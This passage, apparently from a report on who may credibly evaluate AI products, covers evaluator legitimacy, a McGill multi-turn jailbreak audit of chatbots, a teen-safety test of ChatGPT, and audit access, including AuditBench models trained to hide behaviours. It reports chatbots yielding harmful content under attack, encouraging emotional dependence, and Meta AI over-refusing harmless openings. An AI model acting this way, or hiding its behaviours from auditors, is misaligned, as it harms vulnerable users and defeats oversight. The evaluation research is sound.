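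Displacement can happen without bad intentions. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organizations argued in a joint report that Ghana's health insurance authority had greatly overstated how many people it covered. The authority attacked the report but later changed its counting method, and its estimate fell sharply. Both the authority and the World Bank kept calling the report "the Oxfam report", which obscured the Ghanaian partners' role. Still, Rubenstein finds this case much less troubling than the Congolese one, because Ghanaian officials and organizations could and did dispute everything Oxfam said.

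Montanaro has good reason to keep the language of representation, because without it a self-appointed group might have duties mainly to its donors. An evaluator that says it speaks for users should therefore have to justify the claim. Rubenstein's questions also apply to evaluators that make no such claim but whose work shapes the law.

### Four questions for a representative claim

An evaluator that claims to speak for the people an AI system affects should have authorization from those same people, which might be a vote, a paid membership or a signed mandate.

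People affected by an AI system need a way to dispute which harms an evaluator considers or how it portrays users, and some assurance that the evaluator will answer.

Rubenstein quotes the writer Michael Edwards, who says that if campaigning charities turn out to be wrong about trade, farmers will suffer, not the charities. Similarly, an evaluator that wrongly condemns a useful product suffers less than the people who lose it. Those people would have some protection if they could dismiss the evaluator's leaders or withdraw from its membership.

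One test of a claim to speak for affected people is whether they recognize it. In Montanaro's account, Bono represents Africans in practice because the leaders of rich countries accept him as Africans' representative. The leaders' recognition explains his influence but does not entitle him to speak for Africans. Rubenstein argues that representation is democratically legitimate only if the people represented believe they are being represented well.

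Public Citizen, a US consumer organization, does better on these questions than most. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, its report on AI companion apps, the organization says that it represents consumer interests and has more than one million members and supporters (Claypool, 2026). Its members have given it some authority by joining. But the figure combines members with supporters, and a large membership does not show that members can choose or dismiss the leadership.

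Public Citizen's members are also not necessarily the people in the report, who are mostly lonely adults and teenagers attached to chatbots. Some of those users disagree with Public Citizen about what should happen to these products. Public Citizen had urged OpenAI to suspend the voice mode of its GPT-4o model as a danger to vulnerable people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company later restored it for paying customers. Public Citizen may still be right that the product is bad for these users, since the attachment may itself be the harm, but it cannot claim to voice their wishes.

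The Youth AI Safety Institute, whose adult staff pose as teenagers, has a weaker claim to represent anyone. Teenagers did not appoint the staff and cannot threaten the institute's future as easily as funders can. To object on equal terms with the company, teenagers would need the same chance to correct findings before publication. The institute could test whether teenagers find its scripts recognizable by showing them to a sample of teenagers and asking whether anyone they know talks like that.

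None of this makes the institute's work improper. Minors have few ways to authorize anyone to speak for them, and recruiting real teenagers in crisis as testers would be dangerous. Surveys can help evaluators choose which harms to test for. Claypool cites one by Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, in which about a third of more than 1,000 teenagers had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. That is a good reason to test such conversations, but it doesn't authorize anyone to speak for the teenagers who have them. The institute's claim that it tries to protect them is easier to defend.

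A technical nonprofit without members may make no representative claim. It needs nobody's authorization to measure how long a software task an AI model can finish alone. The four questions become relevant when it tells a legislature how much risk the public should accept, because that is a judgement about other people's interests. Rubenstein's concern about displacement can arise before it gives any such advice. If ministers base a law on the nonprofit's tests and consult nobody else, the nonprofit has displaced other voices even if all its numbers are correct.

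### What members add to a sound test

In a hypothetical case, two groups test a chatbot that advises tenants facing eviction. They ask it the same 1,000 questions, score the answers by the same rules and publish everything. Both find that 80 answers are wrong. One group is a tenants' union with thousands of members who use the chatbot, while the other has a capable staff but no members.

The 8% figure is equally credible from either group. The union's members cannot change it by voting, and having more of them would not correct careless scoring. Members might even make the union less careful if they were angry with the chatbot's owner and wanted a damning result.

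The groups are not equally entitled to decide what to ask. The second group's staff might concentrate on legal errors, while tenants might know that the chatbot's worst answers concern deadlines, or that it goes wrong when someone writes in broken English. Such knowledge can improve the test. Adan and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's technical adequacy (its rigour and scale) from its contextual validity (how well it fits the setting it is meant to describe). Affected people can often spot a poor fit that a statistician would miss.

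They also have a special role in deciding how much failure is acceptable. Suppose the company offers a cautious setting that cuts the wrong answers from 80 to 20 by declining 260 questions, 200 of which the chatbot would have answered correctly. Tenants would then get 720 correct answers instead of 920. The cautious setting suits a tenant who can walk to a legal advice office, but one with no other source of help may prefer more answers despite the greater risk. The data show what each setting offers but not which is the better choice, and the second group's staff have no better claim to decide that than anyone else.

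The union's claim has limits too. It cannot accept a risk on behalf of tenants who never joined, who may be the poorest or most isolated. Its members cannot waive the interests of third parties. If the chatbot helped some tenants forge documents, a vote of tenants would not settle whether landlords should put up with that. Some thresholds, such as a minimum standard for responding to a suicidal user, should not depend on a vote at all.

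### How affected people take part

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 study of algorithm auditors by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, recommended that auditors directly involve the people a system is most likely to harm. More recent evidence suggests that participation remains uneven. Adan and colleagues cite a 2025 mapping of evaluations of AI's social effects, by Reuel and others, which found that the Global South was consistently underrepresented among the evaluators.

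People can complain about a system without being invited to participate. ICAAD, a human rights nonprofit, describes two government systems that their victims helped to expose or end. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning program to flag parents as likely childcare-benefit fraudsters, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Journalists, lawyers and the parents themselves exposed the scandal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than a learning system, compared annual tax records with fortnightly welfare payments and so produced false debts for people with irregular earnings. Government lawyers warned in November 2014 that the scheme did not fit the law, but it ran from July 2015 until November 2019, ending after Victoria Legal Aid challenged it in court.

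ICAAD, which raises money for this kind of work, concludes that civil society was in effect the accountability system. It chose cases in which outsiders eventually succeeded, so the cases can't show how often complaints fail. They do show that a complaint can reveal harm no tester thought to look for. But people complain only after something has gone wrong, and complaints undercount those who don't know that an automated system has produced a wrong result about them.

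Donated data can give evaluators a more direct view of what people type into AI systems. A chatbot user might, for example, export months of conversations and give them to a research group. But volunteers are not a random sample, and their logs may contain other people's private information. Donors may also have no influence over how their data is used. Adan and colleagues describe a Barcelona study of software that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and the published paper credits ten African co-authors with collecting images. All the design, training and analysis took place in Europe.

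In a user-led audit, affected people choose the questions and run the test themselves. The nearest example in the African research is Uhura, a test by Masakhane, a community of researchers in African languages. Masakhane translated two English tests, of science knowledge and truthfulness, into six African languages and tried them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adan and colleagues count this as African-led design but note that a translated test can bring in the assumptions of the original. Such a test may therefore not be locally grounded, even if local people run it.

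Panels suit choices between competing harms, such as the tenants' choice between wrong answers and refusals. Members can hear the evidence, question the testers and set a threshold before anyone sees the results. Research for the Ghanaian health report included similar round-table discussions among health groups, trade unions and others at several stages. An Oxfam official told Rubenstein that the partners had handled the work equally. An official from one of the Ghanaian organizations agreed in part, but thought that Oxfam should "lead from behind". Their disagreement suggests that whoever convenes and pays for a panel can keep much of the control over it.

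### Authority over the design and over the infrastructure

Adan and colleagues have examined that control in AI evaluation. They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes authority over the framework, such as the definition of harm and the scoring rules, and a lesser authority over content, which lets someone contribute tasks or translations within a framework set by others. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. They then ask on what terms evaluators can use these resources, whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose, and how independent the evaluators are.

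One study searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Who led the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint test; Barcelona ultrasound study; Georgia Tech and Google study of medical AI | None in the joint test; not assessed in the other two |
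| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench language tests | Partial |
| Africans | Shared | InkubaLM language model | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI speech study; SAfriSenti social media study | High |
| Africans | None used | Critique of a medical benchmark; review of AI in universities | Assessed for the written analysis only |

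Design authority alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that their definitions partly produce this result, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding rules define "partial" independence as control of design and publication combined with reliance on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project with African design and outside infrastructure could hardly score higher. The table is better evidence of how often evaluators are in that position than of how it affects them, and twelve projects with good public records are too few to give a reliable frequency.

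SAfriSenti's researchers labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages without dedicated funding, using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. The Barcelona team needed only one ordinary graphics card. The need for expensive hardware therefore cannot explain why African researchers were in charge of SAfriSenti but were confined to collecting images for the Barcelona project.

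To find out whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests that the international network of government AI institutes ran in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. All ten members took part in each test, except that the United States missed the last one. This gave the study 29 records, each describing what one institute did in one test.

Kenya, the only African member, gained a larger role over time. In the February test, Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, and Kenyan staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. They found that a model sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The July test covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added regional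 risks to the test. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring. Kenya's institute was one of four that contributed substantially to the July test's design without leading it, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

Poverty does not fully explain this division of work, since Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the three tests. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. Two of the joint tests are also among the twelve African projects, so the two sets of evidence partly overlap.

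In the July test, scores given by AI models disagreed with human reviewers' scores in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not say that the distribution of authority caused the errors. The February results support this caution, because disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan helped to lead that test and ran models itself. Authority gives a country the chance to notice and correct bad scoring in its own language, but does not guarantee that the scoring will be good.

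Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test should lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. They should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The same conditions would suit a tenants' panel. If its members write the questions but someone else scores the answers and keeps the software, they cannot check whether the next version of the chatbot still gets the deadlines wrong.

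## The technical skill and resources a sound test needs

A tenants' panel that controls its own test can still run it badly. If the panel asks each question only once, or scores answers more harshly in June than in March, the company has good reason to dismiss the result. Avoiding such mistakes takes capacity, meaning an evaluator's skills, staff, money, data and computing power.

### What makes a product test sound

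A sound test needs a specific harm and a scoring rule. An evaluator can measure how often a chatbot names a crisis service after a teenager discloses a plan for suicide, but not whether the chatbot is "bad for teenagers". The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to score borderline cases, such as a reply that only suggests talking to a parent.

The prompts should resemble what the people in question would type, including slang, typos and half-serious remarks. Red teaming is the exception, because it imitates a determined user.

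Each prompt also needs several runs. A chatbot that fails on 30% of attempts will still pass three in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

Scorers vary too, so at least two should mark the same replies independently, and the evaluator should publish how far they agreed. Raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If two people each marked 10% of replies as harmful at random, they would agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. If the two scorers agreed on 91% of replies, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

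Testing a comparison product helps show whether a failure is avoidable. If every chatbot fails, the test may be unreasonable, but if one passes, its competitors could probably do better.

The evaluator should also record test dates and model versions, because an update can change the results. Gemini was updated during the McGill audit, and Steel and colleagues repeated their API tests on the new model. Attacks that sought self-harm content succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, down from 10 of 12, while those that sought cyberbullying content succeeded in 6 of 6, up from 1 of 6. If a result were labelled only "Gemini, 2026", readers could not tell which version was tested and so could not use it to judge the risk of either harm.

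Other people need the prompts, replies and scoring rules to find mistakes in a test. An evaluator can reasonably hold back the most dangerous material and share it privately with the developer and other researchers.

### The Canadian chatbot audit

The audit by McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy meets most of these criteria. Canada's Bill C-34 lists seven categories of harm. The team left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons and tested the other six: non-consensual intimate images, cyberbullying of children, inducing children to harm themselves, fomenting hatred, inciting violence, and violent extremism. Within these six categories, the team defined ten specific outputs a chatbot should not produce.

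The team tested seven systems: the APIs and consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the Meta AI app. In every conversation, an open-source AI model played the user, opening with a harmless topic and taking up to 20 turns to try to get the harmful content. The team ran each combination of ten targets, two languages (English and French) and seven systems three times, for a total of 420 conversations.

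A second AI model scored each reply by a published formula. It decided whether the chatbot had refused, then rated the reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and again for how specific it was:

score = (1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75, which just meets the success threshold. Steel and colleagues say the threshold requires at least 4 on both scales, but a reply rated 5 and 3 also scores 0.75, so the score alone is a slightly looser test than they intended.

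Each run counts as a success if any single reply reaches the threshold. This suits the question of whether a persistent user can get the content, but it also magnifies scoring errors. If the judge wrongly passed 1% of replies, a 20-turn conversation would have an 18% chance of a false success. The judge seems to have done much better than that, at least with refusals. Claude's API had one success in 60 runs, so the judge must have rejected more than a thousand of its replies. Human editors also reviewed transcripts and found few errors, though the team published no agreement figure.

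Repeating the tests was worthwhile because in 27% of the combinations of target, language and system, the runs did not all end the same way. The figure was 50% for Gemini's system and 35% for ChatGPT's. Some of this variation comes from the attacking model, which wrote new prompts each time, rather than from the chatbots themselves.

The audit's main omission is a measure of excessive caution. Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of runs, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect mark on a test that scored only harmful replies.

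### How much the 35% figure can tell you

The attacks succeeded in 145 of 420 runs, or 34.5%. Another 420 runs would give a somewhat different number, and a 95% confidence interval expresses how different. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest version starts with the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation:

√(0.345 × 0.655 / 420) = 0.023

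Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points, and so an interval from about 30% to 39%.

This calculation treats the 420 runs as independent, but they came in seven groups of 60, and runs on the same system tend to end alike. After 59 failed attacks on Claude's API, we learn little about chatbots in general from a sixtieth. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 60 runs per group, a ρ of only 0.05 would nearly double the width of the interval.

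In this audit ρ is about 0.38, which multiplies the variance by about 23. For a claim about chatbots in general, the 420 runs therefore carry roughly as much information as 18 independent ones. Treating the seven systems' rates as seven observations gives an interval of about 7% to 62%. This interval is also rough, because the systems come from only four companies and the team chose them for their large user bases, not at random. For a claim about these seven systems alone, the variation between them is not a source of sampling error, and the interval of 30% to 39% is about right.

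An average across these seven systems is of little use. The table gives the number of successful attacks on each system, calculated from the published percentages, with Wilson confidence intervals, which work better for small counts.

| System | Successful attacks in 60 runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 40 | 67% | 54% to 77% |
| Gemini API | 37 | 62% | 49% to 73% |
| ChatGPT API | 37 | 62% | 49% to 73% |
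| ChatGPT app | 23 | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Claude app | 4 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| Meta AI app | 3 | 5% | 2% to 14% |
| Claude API | 1 | 2% | 0.3% to 9% |

Only ChatGPT's app has a rate close to the pooled rate. The pooled rate also depends on which systems the team included, and would have been 23% without Gemini. The gap between the top three systems and the bottom three is far too large to be due to chance, but the order within each group means little.

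The results for individual harms come from even fewer runs. ChatGPT's app helped with sexual deepfakes in 6 of 6 runs, which is alarming, but six runs are too few to rule out a true rate well below 100%. Language made little difference for most systems. The exception was Gemini's API, where attacks succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones, although the previous model had shown no such gap.

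### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a slower kind of test, in which people posed as users. Testers ran the first round from July 13 to August 17, 2026, ending the day before OpenAI announced the teen mode, and the second from August 25 to September 28. Most accounts had a stated age between 13 and 17, and some were linked to a parent's account. The institute reported failures in parental alerts, crisis referrals, friend-like talk, Study mode and age prediction.

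The new accounts that produced no parental alerts belonged to four fictional teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations were explicit and lasted up to an hour. The rest of the testing, which included hundreds of crisis prompts over several weeks, produced only four alerts. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager says.

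OpenAI objected to the test's timing because two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute checked and found that only some of its accounts had been linked that long, but it stood by its interpretation. It did not say how many, though only those accounts count as evidence against the feature. The lack of alerts could also have other explanations. The new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were paid. Alerts about eating disorders did not begin until September 10, so no earlier conversation on that subject could have triggered one. A better test would link both free and paid accounts, wait a day, and then hold the same conversations on each.

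The test of crisis referrals was more careful. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 mental-health prompts in advance and decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers then checked what the replies offered.

| What the reply offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
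| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from its 74% referral rate after the launch. It had missed 23% before the launch, and with 201 prompts, a rise of three percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance. The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, though by a simple calculation it could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points. Encouragement to tell an adult did not count as a resource, so a reply that urged a teenager to tell her mother immediately was scored as a miss if it mentioned no service.

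The totals also hide large changes in both directions. After the launch, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. In both rounds, 88% of replies about suicide and self-harm offered some resource, below the institute's 95% threshold. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none needed one.

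OpenAI disputes the trend. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported the company's claim that its own larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the same period. Both sides could be right. The institute measured replies to a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI counted what real users saw, and that number would rise if more teenagers brought up a crisis. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

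OpenAI's rules for the teen mode say that ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. The institute tested this with 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the mode launched, and most of the replies hardly changed. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour. It also told a teenager whose friends worried about how much the teenager talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

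Study mode is supposed to teach students how to solve a problem instead of giving them the answer. Parents can schedule hours in which new chats start in this mode, but testers left it easily, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that, after consulting education experts and teenagers, it had deliberately let students leave the mode. Both sides agree about what the feature does but disagree about whether parents who set study hours should expect it to keep students in the mode.

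OpenAI's age prediction is meant to catch teenagers who register as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school, and said they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and that such users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old could use the adult version for at least a week, but seven days is too short to show that the system fails.

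The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" on two of its eight principles, "High" risk on four and "Moderate" on two. Under the institute's rating table, a severe harm makes a product unacceptable unless the harm is unlikely. That rule made the overall rating "Unacceptable", even though ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The rating depends on counting a missed referral as a severe harm. That is defensible when a teenager's life may be at stake, but a parent who sees only the rating could easily assume that ChatGPT did something worse than miss a referral.

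The institute best met the criteria for a sound test on realism and on setting its rules in advance. Its testers used the actual app, and psychiatrists decided which prompts needed a referral before anyone saw the replies. The earlier round gave it a useful comparison, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The test could not separate the effects of any such change from those of the teen mode. The institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, which is a serious gap for judging whether a reply sounds like a friend, though a minor one for checking whether it names a hotline. It published only a sample of its prompts, so OpenAI and other researchers cannot check the missed referrals one by one.

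Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) draws on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, which researchers conducted with Stanford psychiatrists. In its tests of apps designed for teenagers, the institute found that an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. So a much faster alert is feasible, though perhaps harder for a product with over a billion users.

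### Whether a failure can happen, how often, and with what harm

Headlines about tests like these tend to conflate whether a product can fail in a certain way, how often it does so in ordinary use, and how much harm results.

Both tests answer the first question well. A transcript in which a chatbot writes harmful content for a tester settles that it can.

Neither test can show how often failures happen in real use. The McGill attacker behaved like a determined user who knew some tricks, and the institute's prompts contained far more crises than real teenagers' chats do. Suppose that teenagers have a million conversations with a chatbot in a week, that a thousand of these include a crisis, and that the chatbot misses 26% of them, or 260. An outside test can estimate the miss rate if its prompts are realistic, but the number of conversations that include a crisis has to come from the company's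 records or from logs that users donate.

The amount of harm depends partly on what the chatbot provides. Steel and colleagues found that the protections against deepfakes and cyberbullying were often easy to bypass, but the replies contained little more than a pointer to a tool or a generic insult. Self-harm content was harder to get from some systems but more dangerous, because a user could act on it directly. Of the 49 self-harm runs in which a chatbot offered a crisis resource, 3 still produced the harmful content, so the institute's referral rates alone are not an adequate measure of safety.

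Harm also depends on what the user does next and on whether they could have quickly found the same material through a search. Researchers would have to study real users over time to find out, because running more test prompts would not answer either question.

Advocacy groups often choose prompts in order to produce failures, and this is a common complaint about their tests. The practice is sound when the question is whether a failure is possible, just as a crash test is fair even though engineers drive the car into a wall on purpose. One failure proves that a failure is possible, however hard the tester looked for it. But even 500 failures don't show how often a system fails if someone selected the prompts because they worked. A group that turns such a collection into a percentage of "dangerous responses" is making a claim about frequency that it cannot support.

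Developers sometimes overlook that good results have a similar limit. If a product passes all of n independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Sixty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 5%. To show that a product fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Advocacy groups can do a lot to answer the complaint by finalizing their prompts before seeing any replies, publishing how many they tried, and including harmless prompts to catch excessive caution. The institute's reuse of its July prompts also helps, because nobody could have chosen them to make the new mode look bad.

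### Staff, expertise and computing power

A test can be cheap to run. The McGill team spent about $42 on API charges for some 26,000 requests. It ran the attacking model on a single H100, a specialized processor for AI, in a university computing cluster, and used the free versions of the consumer apps. The $42 does not cover the three researchers' time or the human reviewers, and an organization without a university cluster would have to rent the processor. Building the software took skill because it had to operate four companies' websites as a person would, detect when a filter had intervened, and discard conversations in which the attacker made a mistake. Only about 58% of attempts produced a valid run.

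Academic labs are well placed to automate tests because they have programmers, statisticians and shared computers, but they may lack people who know how a particular harm develops. For example, none of the McGill team's three authors is listed as a clinician, and the audit scored self-harm and terrorism on the same general scale.

The Youth AI Safety Institute has the opposite strengths. Besides the three psychiatrists who sorted its prompts, it had a panel of four experts, at least three of whom reviewed the replies to each prompt. But testing by hand is slow. The institute says a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. It has begun working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, to find quick, trustworthy methods. An obvious step would be to have psychiatrists score a few hundred replies, check how closely an AI judge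 agrees with them, and use the judge for the rest only if it agrees closely enough.

Government institutes can hire specialists in subjects that few charities could cover, such as cyberattacks. But the institutes' resources differ greatly, as the division of work between Singapore and Kenya in the joint tests suggests. For a test of conversations with teenagers, a government institute would need much the same kind of clinicians as an advocacy group.

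Commercial auditors know how to gather evidence, sample records and document their reasoning. They can add psychiatrists or programmers to a team if the client will pay, so their capacity varies with the contract. A developer that wants a cheap certificate can buy a review of only its paperwork, so anyone reading an audit should check whether the auditor tested the product.

Developers can devote far more resources to a single question than most outside evaluators can. Steel and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested one set of filters, 405 people spent 4,720 hours trying to break them, and the company paid $95,000 in rewards. An outsider could find a serious fault with less, but would need a similar effort to show that a filter has no general weakness.

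### Capacity in the wider sector

Few civil society organizations resemble the Youth AI Safety Institute. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such organizations, received 293 responses to a worldwide survey about AI. Its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports that only 17% of respondents' organizations try to influence how others develop, deploy or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

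Respondents mentioned a lack of money and of skilled staff, and a group without funds cannot hire or train a specialist. A respondent in Nigeria wrote that the country lacked local experts who could audit proprietary AI systems for bias, and that without them "we cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". Others lacked basic information, and a group cannot test a welfare office's algorithm if it does not know that the office has one. About 45% said that organizations do not disclose when and how they use AI, and 38% said that developers do not explain how their systems work.

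Technical experience is also rare. According to CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI*, 63 of the 293 organizations use no AI, and most of the rest use it in limited ways, usually for research. Only 37, about 13%, have built their own AI tool. These figures describe civil society broadly, not groups that set out to test products, and an organization can run a good test by hand without having built software. Still, they suggest that few groups could automate a test without help.

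Some groups have specialized skills that would be useful in a test. The Jordan Open Source Association, for example, built Nuha, an open-source model that detects gender-based hate speech in Arabic dialects. Its developers could help check a chatbot's replies in those dialects, where a general-purpose AI judge may miss insults that local readers would recognize.

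## How much access to the model an evaluator needs

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question, and more access does not always give a better answer. Nuha's developers, for example, could judge from a chatbot's replies whether they contain insults in an Arabic dialect, but they would need the company's own data to find out whether it had trained the chatbot on abusive posts.

### From the chat window to company records

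A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights turn the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. An evaluator may see only the finished reply or also some of these steps. The table uses the example of the chatbot that advises tenants.

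| Access | What the evaluator sees | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The replies users get, after the company's filters and settings have acted | How often does the chatbot give a tenant the wrong deadline? |
| API | Replies with fewer added safeguards, and control over some settings | Are the deadlines still wrong without the company's added instructions? |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token in a reply | Was the right deadline almost as likely as the wrong one? |
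| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it produces a reply | Does the model represent the right deadline while stating a wrong one? |
| Weights | The whole model, which the evaluator can run, alter and retrain | Would a little retraining bring out advice on forging documents? |
| Training data | The text and examples that shaped the model | Did the company use landlords' guidance but not tenants'? |
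| Company records | Internal test results, design decisions and usage logs | Did staff know about the wrong deadlines before the launch? |

The chat window and the API both give black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals and "white-box" for full use of the weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in one part of the calculation would change the result. Access to training data and company records is "outside-the-box." One kind of access does not always include another, because a researcher who has the weights may never see the filters in the app.

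### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied mainly on black-box access. Their case for going further has four premises:

1. An AI system accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter.
2. Some serious failures occur only on inputs that testers are unlikely to guess.
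3. Access to the model's internals can reveal such failures.
4. Other faults lie in the training data or in the company's decisions, which neither replies nor weights fully reveal.

They conclude that an audit needs white-box and outside-the-box access if it is to be rigorous.

Even ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words number 10⁴⁰, so an evaluator cannot test every prompt. Someone can train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, and a tester who never types the phrase will see nothing wrong. Some prompts that defeat a model's safeguards look like gibberish, so a person would hardly ever think of them.

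White-box methods can find prompts that make a model fail because gradients show which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failure. Retraining can expose abilities that a model's refusals conceal. Researchers have almost entirely undone safety training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot would have no basis for treating the two differently.

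Outsiders can still get some of the benefits of white-box access, however, by working on open models. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts developed through white-box searches on an open model.

A later experiment gives only partial support to premise 3. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. No white-box tool did as well as the best black-box ones, and one that altered the activations to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

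This result is weak evidence against white-box access itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use the evidence a tool had produced, or could not separate it from noise, so a better investigator might do more with the same tools. The winning "black-box" tool also had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, which a consumer app does not allow. A group with access only to the app would be closer to the 35.5%.

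Premise 4 is the hardest to challenge. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and prompting a model could not have replaced that examination. But the premise matters only to an evaluator who asks about causes or the company's conduct. An evaluator who wants to know how often the tenants' chatbot is wrong does not need the training data.

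### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access adds to three kinds of audit. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose something to audit, such as whether a reply is a lie, in models for which the researchers already know the right answer.
2. Train a "probe", a small neural network that plays the auditor. It receives what an auditor would see and gives a verdict or an estimate.
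3. Vary three resources: how far into the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and how large it is. Its size stands for the auditor's computing power.
4. Run every combination 64 times with different random draws.
5. Find the combinations that perform equally well. If many queries with little access match few queries with more access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

Only a researcher with full access can run such an experiment, but its results can help others decide what to ask a company for.

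One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a system's average answers for two groups. If a system approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and let the probe make 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

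This makes sense because a fairness gap lies entirely in the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is sampling error. If an auditor simply counted answers, the standard error of the estimated gap could be as large as √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2), or 0.5, with two queries per group, but at most 0.1 with 50. Looking at activations does little to reduce the number of queries needed.

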